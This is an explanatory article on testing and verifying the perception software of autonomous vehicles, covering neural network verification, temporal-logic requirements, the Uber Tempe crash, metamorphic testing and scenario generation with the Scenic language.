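# Testing the Perception of Autonomous Vehicles and Robots by Simulation and Falsification

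## What a perception component does, and why it is tested rather than proved correct

A perception component is the software in an autonomous vehicle or robot that turns sensor data into information about the surroundings, for example that a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead. It is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters that engineers fit to example images rather than write by hand. The rest of the vehicle's software acts on this information, so a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision even when every other part works as intended.

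Engineers check such components mostly by testing them on recorded images, on test tracks and in simulated traffic, where a program can also search for conditions in which the vehicle fails. Mathematical proof, which chip designers use routinely, would give stronger assurance, but it has had little success with perception. One reason is that the networks are large. A harder problem is that nobody can write down precisely what the proof would have to show.

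### From a camera image to the brakes

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017), for example, models automatic emergency braking as a camera with a neural network that processes its images, a controller that brakes according to the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and the car itself. The requirement in this model is that the car always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle in front.

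A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels enters the network as 1,800,000 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Detection marks regions of the image that may contain an object, usually as boxes with a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Classification gives each remaining box a class, such as pedestrian or car; many networks detect and classify in one pass. Tracking links boxes across successive images, so that a pedestrian who appears in several images counts as one person with a position and a speed. Planning compares the pedestrian's likely path with the car's to determine whether the car should brake. If it should, the controller applies brake pressure, the car slows, and the next image changes as a result.

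Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the pedestrian stands still 30 metres ahead, and full braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second. Stopping then takes 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres, so the car must start to brake more than 23.75 metres from her to keep the required 5 metres. Suppose also that the camera takes 30 images a second and that the computer and brakes act without delay. If the network misses the pedestrian in the first 12 images and detects her in the 13th, the car has covered 6 metres and stops 5.25 metres from her. With one more miss, it stops 4.75 metres from her and violates the requirement.

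The usual scores for a network do not reflect this difference. Dreossi and colleagues use the standard definitions, in which a false negative is an image with an obstacle that the network fails to report, a false positive is a reported obstacle that is not there, and the error rate is the sum of both divided by the number of images. The 13th miss adds as much to the error rate as the first. An error can also concern something other than an object's class, such as its distance. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulated case in which a car was to change lanes once an obstacle came closer than 15, and the network put the distance at 14.5 when it was really 30.

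Before engineers can test for such errors, they have to define the conditions the braking system is designed for, such as city streets in daylight at up to 60 km/h. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers then describe scenarios within the ODD, such as "the car approaches a pedestrian who steps off the kerb". This description leaves open the speed, the distance, the height of the sun and the colour of the pedestrian's coat. Once every such parameter has a value, the scenario is concrete and a simulator can run it.

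To judge the run, a tester needs the ground truth, meaning what was really in the scene. A simulator already has it, because the simulator placed the pedestrian. For real images, people have to draw the boxes by hand, or instruments have to measure the positions. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) calls this more expensive but still reasonably accessible in controlled experiments.

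Tests also differ in whether the network's outputs affect its later inputs. In an open-loop test, the network processes a fixed set of images and engineers compare its outputs with the ground truth. In a closed-loop test, its outputs affect the braking, and the car's motion determines what the camera records next. Engineers can count thirteen misses in a row in an open-loop test, but they need a closed-loop test to measure the resulting stopping distance of 4.75 metres.

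### No formula for a pedestrian

Formal verification uses algorithms to prove that a system has a given property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes its three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ the system should have. The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ under every environment behavior that E allows, and some tools also return a proof. If it returns no, it typically also gives a counterexample, which is a run in which Φ fails.

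Now let Φ be "whenever the image shows a pedestrian, the network outputs *pedestrian*". To verify Φ, we would need to express "the image shows a pedestrian" as a formula over 1,800,000 numbers, and no such formula exists. A pedestrian may be a child in a carnival costume, a man half hidden behind a van, or a smudge ten pixels tall in the rain. People recognise all three but can't state the rule they use. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry judge that writing formal specifications for learned components is "hard, perhaps even impossible" where the task amounts to a version of the Turing test, with human judgement as the standard. The difficulty comes from the task, so it would remain if hand-written code replaced the network. If we had the formula and could compute it quickly, it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and we wouldn't need the network.

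Machine learning uses labelled images in place of a formula that defines correct behaviour. A later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* observes that such data is often the only specification available. But labels give the right answer only for a finite set of images, whereas a property in the formal-methods sense covers every possible input.

A more promising approach is to specify how accurate the network's estimates must be instead of describing pixels. Mitra and colleagues point out that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by the colour density of pixels, but easy to require that the estimated distance from the lane's centre differ from the true distance by no more than some bound. A program can check that requirement on any test run for which it has the ground truth. However, the true distance is not among the network's inputs, so tools that analyse only the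 network, from pixels to output, cannot prove the requirement. They would also need a model of how a street at a given moment becomes an image, including the effects of the lens, dirt on it, light and weather.

The number of possible images is a separate problem, and only part of the difficulty. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Nobody could test them all, but that alone does not rule out a proof, because proofs treat whole sets of inputs at once. Engineers can prove that a circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers is correct, even though it has 2 to the power 128 possible inputs, because addition has a definition. By contrast, nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, and nobody can define which ones a camera on a street might record.

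The environment model E is not much easier. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. The traditional remedy is a model that allows more behaviour than reality does, so that a proof for the model also holds for reality. In traffic, this produces so many spurious counterexamples, such as scenarios in which cars constantly swerve for no reason, that the verifier's result is useless.

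### What a proof about a network does cover

Researchers have become fairly good at proving properties of image networks that don't require a definition of a pedestrian. The most common is local robustness. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines it for an image x₀ with correct class y. The definition covers every image x that differs from x₀ by at most ε under some measure of distance, often the largest change to any single pixel value. The margin for each x is the network's score for y minus its highest score for any other class. The network is robust at x₀ if the smallest margin over all these images is greater than zero.

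The best current tools prove this by working through the network layer by layer, computing upper and lower bounds on each internal value that hold for every image in the set. If the lower bound on the final margin is positive, the proof is done. If not, the bounds may be too loose, so the tool splits the problem into cases, such as one where part of the network is active and one where it is inactive, and computes new bounds for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, which makes large networks hard to verify.

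Such a proof shows that no small change of pixel values alters the classification, including malicious changes that random testing would almost never find. But a person assigned the class y by looking at x₀, so the proof assumes the correct answer for that image and extends it only to near-copies, not to the next photograph. These copies can be very close to the original. One set of problems in the annual competition for these tools concerns an indoor camera that shifts by, for example, a hundred-thousandth of a metre, a distance the car in the braking example covers in less than a microsecond.

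That competition gives the best picture of how far the methods have scaled. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of neural networks an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, although the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and the rest by counterexample. Small problems account for a good deal of that high share. Nearly a third of the total, 1,080, concern a sentence classifier with 30 inputs. The largest image network has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, about a twelfth of the values in a 1000 by 600 colour image. It accounts for 18 problems. Another set of six problems has up to 1.2 million inputs.

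The entry closest to a vehicle's perception component is an object detector, a simplified version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network and images shrunk to 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one bounding box still predicts the same object with enough confidence after small changes to the image. A detector could satisfy this property and still report pedestrians who are not there.

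Training a network so that its robustness can be proved also makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report figures for such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. If each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one network classifies 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifier can confirm robustness for 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classifies 57.2 per cent correctly, which is too low for a pedestrian detector on the road, and the verifier can confirm robustness for 35.5 per cent.

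The provers also contain mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Among those eight, the number of such errors ranged from 1 for the winner to 955 for an early prototype with a known bug. Troxell and colleagues built test problems whose right answers are known from their construction, and used them to find an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers.

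Another kind of problem in the competition comes closer to proving correctness. Its networks combine an image generator with a network that estimates distance. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Because the true distance is an input, a verifier can prove that the estimate stays close to it over small ranges of the five inputs. The proof covers only pictures this generator can produce, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels. Applying it to a real camera requires assuming that the generator imitates the camera faithfully, and all conditional guarantees of this kind depend on some form of that assumption.

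### What a test can settle

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose writing an exact specification for the whole car instead of for the network. A requirement such as "stay more than 5 metres from any obstacle" doesn't refer to pixels, and a program can check it against the positions in a simulator. Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. This supplies a usable Φ, but it does not make a proof feasible, since S now contains the network, the physics of the car and often third-party code that only the supplier can inspect. Dreossi and colleagues write that one cannot expect to prove correctness for models of this kind, so they search for failures instead.

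The claim being tested is that the car keeps its 5 metres in every concrete scenario within the stated limits. An ordinary test checks some cases that an engineer chose and supports a conclusion about those cases. In falsification, an algorithm chooses the cases, searching for the smallest remaining distance until the car violates the requirement or the computing budget runs out. One counterexample refutes the claim, however many other runs went well, but it does not refute a claim that failures are rare. Testing that claim requires statistical estimation, in which engineers draw scenarios at random with the probabilities they have in real use and infer, with a stated confidence, how often the car fails. Only formal verification could prove that the car keeps its distance in every scenario, and the proof would apply only to the model given to the verifier.

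If a search uses up its budget without finding a counterexample, that result on its own does not support the claim. There may be no failure, or the search may have looked in the wrong places. The designers of some problems in the verification competition hid counterexamples where standard search methods have difficulty finding them, to catch tools that treat an unsuccessful search as a proof. An unsuccessful search can still provide some evidence if the same search has a record of finding known faults in similar systems, but the evidence then comes from that record.

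A counterexample refutes a claim only about the tested model, in which the street, the light and the pedestrian are all computer graphics. The real car might not fail in the same way, because the simulation differs from reality. A counterexample also doesn't prove that the perception component is at fault. The car in the example needs 18.75 metres to stop, so if the pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of it, the car violates the requirement even with a flawless network.

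## Writing a requirement that perception output can be checked against

Before a program can search for failures, engineers have to define what counts as one. They can base the definition on the vehicle's motion, on the perception component's output, or on how its outputs for related images should agree. Requirements on the vehicle's motion are the easiest to write.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

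Signal temporal logic (STL) builds requirements from conditions on recorded quantities. A condition such as "distance > 5" is true or false at each moment. The words *and*, *or*, *not* and *if ... then* combine conditions, and operators such as *always* (written □) and *eventually* (◇) specify when they must hold. An operator can have a time limit, so ◇[0, 0.3] means "at some moment within the next 0.3 seconds". The requirement that the car stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle is written □(distance > 5).

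A program can use the recorded distances to decide whether a run satisfies this formula and to compute by how much, which is called the run's robustness value. For the condition "distance > 5", the value at each moment is the distance minus 5. *Always* takes the smallest value over the run, and *eventually* takes the largest. *And* takes the smaller of two values, *or* takes the larger, and *not* reverses the sign.

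Suppose the distance shrinks from 30 metres to 17, then 8.4, and finally 6.2. The values at those moments are 25, 12, 3.4 and 1.2, and the run's score is the lowest of them, 1.2. If the closest distance were 3.5 metres, the score would be −1.5. A run satisfies the requirement if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) defines the size of the score as a margin around the run, so the run that scores 1.2 would still pass if every recorded distance were off by less than 1.2 metres.

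Search algorithms use this number to move from passing runs towards failing ones. It is cruder as a measure of danger, because it depends only on the worst moment. A car that comes within 3.5 metres for a tenth of a second scores the same as one that stays that close for ten seconds. When *and* joins a condition in metres to one in metres per second, the score is the smaller of the two numbers regardless of units, so the engineer's choice of scale affects the result.

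A requirement on the vehicle alone has the advantage of describing what people care about. The first of Tuncali and colleagues' five requirements is of this kind. It says that the car must never collide with an object, but they warn that this can be too strict. If a search program controls the other vehicles, it will steer them into the car, and a powerful enough program can always force a collision. They suggest applying the rule only to stationary objects, or adding assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a crash.

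A pass can also mislead. The car may keep its distance even though the camera software missed the pedestrian, because she happened to keep walking. A car that brakes constantly also keeps its distance, so Tuncali and colleagues add a comfort requirement that forbids the car from using more than half its braking force for longer than a set time when no collision is expected. Neither requirement helps an engineer much in deciding whether the network is good enough, because that requires a formula that includes the network's output.

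### The trouble with "visible"

Consider the requirement "a visible pedestrian within 40 metres is reported within 0.3 seconds". The car in the braking example covers 4.5 metres in that time. If the pedestrian comes into view 30 metres ahead, it can still stop 6.75 metres from her, so 0.3 seconds is a sensible limit for that case. (Deriving such limits for a whole vehicle is a subject of its own.) Tuncali and colleagues give a formula of this type, and with the 40 metres added it reads:

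□( *if* visible *and* within 40 m *and* not reported, *then* ◇[0, 0.3] (reported *or* not visible *or* beyond 40 m) )

The simulator provides the distance, and the component's output contains the reports. For "visible", Tuncali and colleagues assume a true-or-false signal, W, that is true when the object is physically visible to the sensor. Someone has to write the program that computes W.

One possible rule is that a pedestrian is visible if at least half of her body is in the camera's line of sight and she is at least 40 pixels tall in the image. A simulator can check this exactly. But a woman in a black coat on an unlit road satisfies the rule even if her pixels are indistinguishable from the background, in which case no perception system could meet the requirement from that image. A child whose head and one arm show between two parked cars fails the rule, so the requirement permits a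 miss that drivers would find unacceptable. An engineer can adjust the thresholds, but only by asking whether a person looking at the image would recognise a pedestrian, so the *if* part of the requirement still depends on a concept for which no formula exists.

The choice also has commercial consequences. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) imagine a car maker and a supplier who have to agree on which objects an image classifier must classify correctly. They could choose every object within range of the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) or every object above a certain size in pixels. The supplier would be responsible for different misses depending on which they chose.

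Even with a perfect definition of "visible", a component can satisfy the formula and still perform badly. At 30 images a second, it could repeatedly report the pedestrian in one image and miss her in the next eight. It could also satisfy the formula by reporting pedestrians everywhere. Engineers therefore also need to require that reports persist, that false reports be limited, and that reported positions be accurate. For position, Tuncali and colleagues require that a visible object not remain undetected or badly located for longer than a set time.

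### Agreement with ground truth

Most perception tests avoid the word "visible" by relying on labels. If a person drew a box around a pedestrian, the network should have found that pedestrian. To decide whether a reported box matches a labelled one, testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Testers commonly accept a detection if the class is right and this ratio is at least 0.5. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the network found, and precision is the share of reported objects that match a label. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so benchmarks often summarise the trade-off as average precision, which is precision averaged over the levels of recall.

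Labels make these scores easy to compute on thousands of real images, and engineers can use the scores to compare networks. On their own, though, the scores are a poor guide to safety. Suppose the network draws a box of the right width around a pedestrian, with its lower edge at her feet, but makes it 20 per cent too short. The box overlap is 0.8, which passes easily. But if the software estimates distance from apparent height, it will place a pedestrian who is 30 metres away at 37.5 metres. A car programmed to brake at 24 metres will then start braking at 19.2 metres and stop 45 centimetres from her.

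Average recall can also hide where the misses occur. If a test set has 10,000 labelled pedestrians, 1,000 of them within 20 metres, and a network finds 9,500, its recall is 95 per cent whether the 500 misses are all farther away or are half of the people within 20 metres. Engineers can reveal the difference by reporting recall separately for each class and range of distance, but some of these groups will be very small. If a test set has only 40 wheelchair users within 20 metres and the network finds all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Recall by distance also doesn't show whether the misses come in a row, as they do in the braking example.

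The labels contain mistakes. If the labels and the network are each wrong about 1 per cent of objects, and their errors are independent, then about half of the disagreements between them come from errors in the labels. As networks improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated the labels in public driving datasets as though a perception system had produced them, checked them for consistency over time, and found contradictions.

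Other disagreements have no right answer. A woman pushing a bicycle could be labelled a pedestrian, a cyclist, or a pedestrian and a bicycle. The labelling instructions can pick one answer, or the test can accept several, but either choice has to fit how the rest of the software uses the class. If the planner predicts that cyclists will ride along the lane and pedestrians will cross it, that choice determines whether the test counts a dangerous answer as an error.

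### If a person can still recognise it

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) replaces part of the undefined concept with a measurement. Its principle is that a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either. Applying this principle requires knowing how large a change people tolerate.

They first define the size of a visual change, Δᵥ, using two existing measures of image quality. Δᵥ is 0 if the change is imperceptible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus a quality score that equals 1 for a perfect copy. This puts blur, frost and darkness on one scale, whereas their settings in an image-editing program would not be comparable. They use a published checklist of hazards to computer vision to select eight changes, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness.

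About 2,000 people then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each type of change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. They sorted the results by Δᵥ and used a statistical test to find the level at which people became less accurate than they were on the originals. For frost on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, that level was 0.84. A program can therefore check whether the network is at least as accurate on frosted images with Δᵥ up to 0.84 as on the originals. Hu and colleagues call this requirement correctness-preservation. Their other requirement, prediction-preservation, needs no labels. It requires the network's answers before and after the change to agree as often as they do when the change is minimal.

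None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though for some networks this result reflects the test more than the network. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, was right on 99.53 per cent of the original images and 99.08 per cent of the noisy ones, a gap of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the gap plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero. With that much uncertainty, a network would have to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible if it starts at 99.53 per cent. The test therefore failed to demonstrate that ResNet50 is reliable, but it did not show that the network is less reliable than people. Some gaps were much wider on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny images, where changing the contrast reduced one network's accuracy from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent.

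Correctness-preservation is also relative to how well the network does on the original images. Hu and colleagues give the example of a network that satisfies it while being right about one original in three and one altered image in three. An engineer therefore still needs a separate requirement on accuracy for clear images. The thresholds also do not transfer between image collections. For frost, the threshold was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment for its own cameras and roads, although viewing 5,000 altered images takes only about 1,000 seconds.

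The method could define part of what "visible" means in the pedestrian requirement. A simulator can render the same street with and without fog, compute Δᵥ, and apply the human threshold. The measure suits changes such as blur, noise and brightness, but would not help with a pedestrian half hidden behind a van. The experiment covered only classifying single still images as "car" or "not car", and Hu and colleagues leave object detection to future work.

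### Relations between two outputs

Prediction-preservation is one of a family of requirements that software testers call metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation states how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way. Testers use these relations when they have no correct output to compare against. For example, no one knows how many pages a search engine should return for a query, but if the user adds a condition, every page in the new results should also be in the old ones. A relation for camera perception might be that mirroring the image should move the reported boxes to the mirrored positions.

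In early 2018, testers applied a relation of this kind to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses a map to discard lidar measurements from outside the road area before it detects obstacles, so a few stray measurements there should never make an obstacle on the road disappear. The testers took recorded lidar frames, which normally have more than 100,000 points each, added random points outside the road area, and compared the number of detected obstacles before and after. The number fell in 27 of 1,000 frames with 10 added points, in 121 with 100 points, and in 335 with 1,000 points. In one frame, 10 points were enough to remove a pedestrian. Baidu's engineers confirmed the error.

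The comparison found this fault without labelled obstacles, but it proves only that one of the two outputs is wrong. A vanished obstacle might have been a false detection. The test also left out Apollo's tracking stage, which might have kept track of an obstacle missed in a single frame, so we cannot tell from the figures how often a car would have failed to brake.

Software can satisfy a relation of this type without being correct in general. If it never detects anything, it can't lose an obstacle, so it always passes. The relation also has to hold for every change the test applies. "Adding fog should not change the answer" holds for light fog but fails once the fog hides the pedestrian. Hu and colleagues criticise metamorphic tests of image networks for using every setting of an image change instead of only the range that people tolerate.

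### The Tempe crash and consistency over time

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the software's records that radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

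| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
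| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the history of her positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. By the time it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer steer around her or brake hard enough within its limits. It then delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

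The system would have largely met a requirement to detect every object within 0.3 seconds, whatever its class. Under a requirement to classify the object correctly in each image, it would have failed on every image, but a system that called the woman a bicycle throughout would have received the same score, even though it would have kept a record of more than five seconds of her movement across the road. The errors were especially harmful because of how they followed one another, which scoring each image separately does not measure.

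Hekmatnejad and colleagues use this crash as their motivating example. They propose that the system assign a class to each new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. A less strict version could require the right class in four images out of five. The strict version needs no ground truth because a program can check it using only the system's output.

STL is awkward for this purpose because it deals with a fixed list of quantities, whereas a perception component outputs a list of objects that changes length from one image to the next. Tuncali and colleagues could use STL only because they assumed ready-made signals for "detected" and "visible". Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) can refer to the objects in each video image and to attributes such as class and confidence. An engineer can use it to write "any object that appears in two consecutive images has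 the same class in both", and limit the rule to objects that appeared more than a second ago. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show a sequence from the KITTI collection of street recordings in which a network breaks this rule by labeling a road user as a cyclist in two images and as a pedestrian in the third.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduce spatio-temporal perception logic, which adds regions of space to TQTL. It can express that an object must not jump from one place to another between images, that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point, or that a car's boxes in successive images must overlap by at least 10 per cent.

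The record of the Uber crash in Tempe suggests why a requirement should cover an object's position as well as its class. A rule about an object's class depends on the identifier the tracking software gives it. If the software assigns a new identifier whenever the class changes, no tracked object ever changes class, and a system that behaves exactly as Uber's did satisfies the rule. To catch this, an engineer would have to add a rule about position, for example that no object may vanish in the middle of the road while a new one appears in the same spot.

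Formulas this expressive take more computing time to check. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that checking arbitrary formulas with time variables is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. They identify a restricted set of formulas that a program can check in polynomial time. Their tool works on recorded data. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built a tool that checks TQTL formulas with spatial operators while the system is running, and connected it to the driving simulator CARLA.

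Consistency rules are easy to check and catch errors that averages hide, but they can miss errors that a system makes consistently. Had Uber's software classified the woman as a vehicle for the whole 5.6 seconds, it would have satisfied the one-second rule, and it might still have predicted that she would continue along her lane. The NTSB gives two further reasons for the wrong prediction, that the software never recognised her as a pedestrian and that its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The investigators also criticise Uber's safety management at length, and the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

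After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. This made changes in class less dangerous without improving the classifier. So the software that uses the class determines how strict a requirement on the class needs to be.

### Using another model as the judge

Engineers can also check perception output with a vision-language model, a network that takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It can answer "Is there a pedestrian on the road?" for millions of unlabelled images, and engineers can ask it questions that no formula covers, such as whether a figure is a person or a poster of one. But the model is itself a perception component without a specification, so its answers can be trusted only as far as its measured error rate on similar images justifies.

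Even if the judge has a low error rate, most of the misses it reports can be false, because missed pedestrians are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 images contain a pedestrian, that the component under test misses 1 per cent of them and reports none where there is none, and that the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of all images. The component misses 100 pedestrians, and the judge correctly flags 99 of those misses. It also wrongly reports a pedestrian in 900 of the 90,000 empty images. Only about one in ten of the 999 alleged misses is real. The judge would still be useful for choosing which images to inspect, since people can look through 999 far more quickly than 100,000. Without that inspection, a tester would put the miss rate at about ten times its true value.

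This calculation optimistically assumes that the judge and the component make mistakes independently. A dark figure on a dark road is hard for both to detect. If both miss the person, they agree, and the test records a correct answer. The judge's error rate on ordinary daytime images would not reveal this problem, so the engineer has to measure how often the judge is wrong on the images that the component gets wrong, using careful human labels.

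## Describing the test conditions and producing the images

Engineers need images of test scenes to check any of these requirements. Random pixel values almost always produce noise, so engineers describe a scene by semantic parameters, which are properties a person might mention, such as the pedestrian's distance or the height of the sun. Software then turns the description into an image.

### From pixels to parameters

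In their study of emergency braking, Dreossi and colleagues start with pictures of a single car on a desert road and vary its sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. Each parameter runs from 0 to 1, so every picture corresponds to a point in a cube. From (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the car moves from close to the camera on the left to far away on the right, and the picture goes from dark to bright. Ten values for each parameter give 1,000 pictures, which a network running at 30 images a second can process in about 33 seconds.

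Concretization maps a point in the cube to a picture, and testers need it to run any test. If the network misses the car in a picture, engineers can use abstraction, which maps the picture back to its point, to find the distance at which the miss occurred and then simulate braking from that distance.

Dreossi and colleagues define abstraction so that no two pictures share a point, which works because they consider only one picture for each combination of values. Thousands of real photographs could show a car 30 metres ahead at the same brightness but differ in the road surface, the make of the car and the shadows. A network that passes the test at one point has therefore been tested on only one of the many pictures that fit the description.

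A simple form of concretization is to paste a picture of a car onto a photograph of a road. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) did this in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, using the road's vanishing point to scale the car with distance. They made 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet, a small detector designed for driving, had a blind spot for cars partway down the road on the right, and the general-purpose detector YOLO had one on the far left. Because they used only one car and one background, they could not tell whether the blind spots would appear on other roads.

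*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) allows many more parameters, including texture, weather and camera position, and writes the whole chain as F(R(θ)). Here θ is the list of parameter values, R produces the image and F is the network. An error in the result can come from R or F, so how engineers produce the image matters as much as the values they choose.

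### Scenic

Choosing each parameter independently doesn't work for scenes with many objects. If a program places a dozen cars at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap, as Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scenic*. They designed a programming language, also called Scenic, in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. Each run of the program draws one concrete scene from that distribution, and a simulator renders it. This program, adapted from one of their examples, describes a badly parked car:

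```
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
angle = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing angle relative to roadDirection
require (distance to spot) <= 30
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. It gives no position, so Scenic places the car by default at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The second line picks a random point on the kerb within the camera's view. The third picks a random angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal probability. The next statement places another car half a metre from the kerb, at that angle to the traffic. Scenic measures the half metre from the car's side, so it must first choose a model to determine the car's width. The last line rejects any scene in which the chosen point is more than 30 metres away.

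Scenic also applies some requirements by default, such as that objects must not overlap and that the camera must be able to see them. It samples candidate scenes and discards those that break a requirement. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts for each scene, which took a few seconds. If the requirements contradict one another, however, the sampling never ends. In this version, the visibility check uses only distance and viewing angle, so an object passes even if a lorry hides it completely.

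The engineer who writes the program chooses the probabilities. In the example, all angles between 10 and 20 degrees are equally likely, which is probably not true of real parked cars. A network's 5 per cent failure rate on the generated scenes is therefore not an estimate of its failure rate on the road. Choosing the probabilities does help engineers find failures, because they can generate rare situations as often as they like.

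The extended version of *Scenic* by Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) adds behaviour over time, so that a parked car can pull out as the test vehicle approaches. Scenarios can be as general as "a car on the road" or as narrow as one car at exact coordinates. An engineer can enter the objects' coordinates from a recorded failure and add the command `mutate`, which by default randomly varies their positions and headings, with standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees respectively.

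Fremont, Yue and colleagues tried the language on SqueezeDet, with images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They presented the results in 2019, and both the network and the graphics are now outdated, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. In one experiment, they trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 images from very general scenarios with one to four cars, then tested it on images from narrower programs for a sunny noon and a rainy midnight. Precision was 85.7 per cent at noon and 72.8 per cent at midnight, while recall was 94.3 per cent at noon and 92.8 per cent at midnight. The bad conditions therefore mainly led to more false or badly placed boxes, and to few additional missed cars. Because the time and the weather changed together, it is unclear from these figures whether darkness or rain caused the drop. Two more programs, for a rainy noon and a clear midnight, could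 have separated the two effects.

A second experiment concerned cars that partly hide one another. Fremont and colleagues started with 5,000 images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's own software drive around at random, and replaced 250 of them with images from a Scenic program for overlapping cars. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent, while precision on ordinary images stayed at about 73 per cent. All the test images came from the same game, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network would improve on real streets.

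They also investigated a picture of a single car that the network had reported as three cars. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, then generated 150 images from each program. Precision was 80.3 per cent when the car's model and colour varied, but only 50.5 per cent when the background varied, so the background was not the main cause of the error. Further variations pointed to the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera. When they replaced a tenth of the training images with pictures of close cars, precision on general scenes rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent.

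### Five ways to produce the images

A Scenic program produces a list of positions, angles and settings, which a simulator then renders. Testers can use several alternatives to a video game, which differ in what the tester can control and how reliable the ground truth is.

| Method | What a tester can control | Source of the ground truth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-engine simulator | Positions, movements, light and weather | The simulator's stored scene | Building streets and objects |
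| Physics-based sensor model | The same, plus properties of sensors and materials | The simulator's stored scene | Measuring sensors and materials, computing time |
| Altered real image | Type and strength of the change, inserted objects | The original label and the position of any insertion | Low once the image has a label |
| Neural reconstruction | Camera path near the recorded one, some objects | Labels and measurements from the recording | A recorded drive and computing time for each place |
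| Generative world model | Text prompts, road layout, driving actions | The requested layout, if the image matches it | Training a large model, computing time for each image |

The simulator CARLA, for example, is built on a commercial game engine. It stores a street as surfaces made of small triangles with colours and textures, and calculates each pixel from the surface visible there and the light falling on it. It can also record which object covers each pixel, so the ground truth includes exact outlines as well as positions. In closed-loop tests, after the car brakes, CARLA moves the camera and renders a new image.

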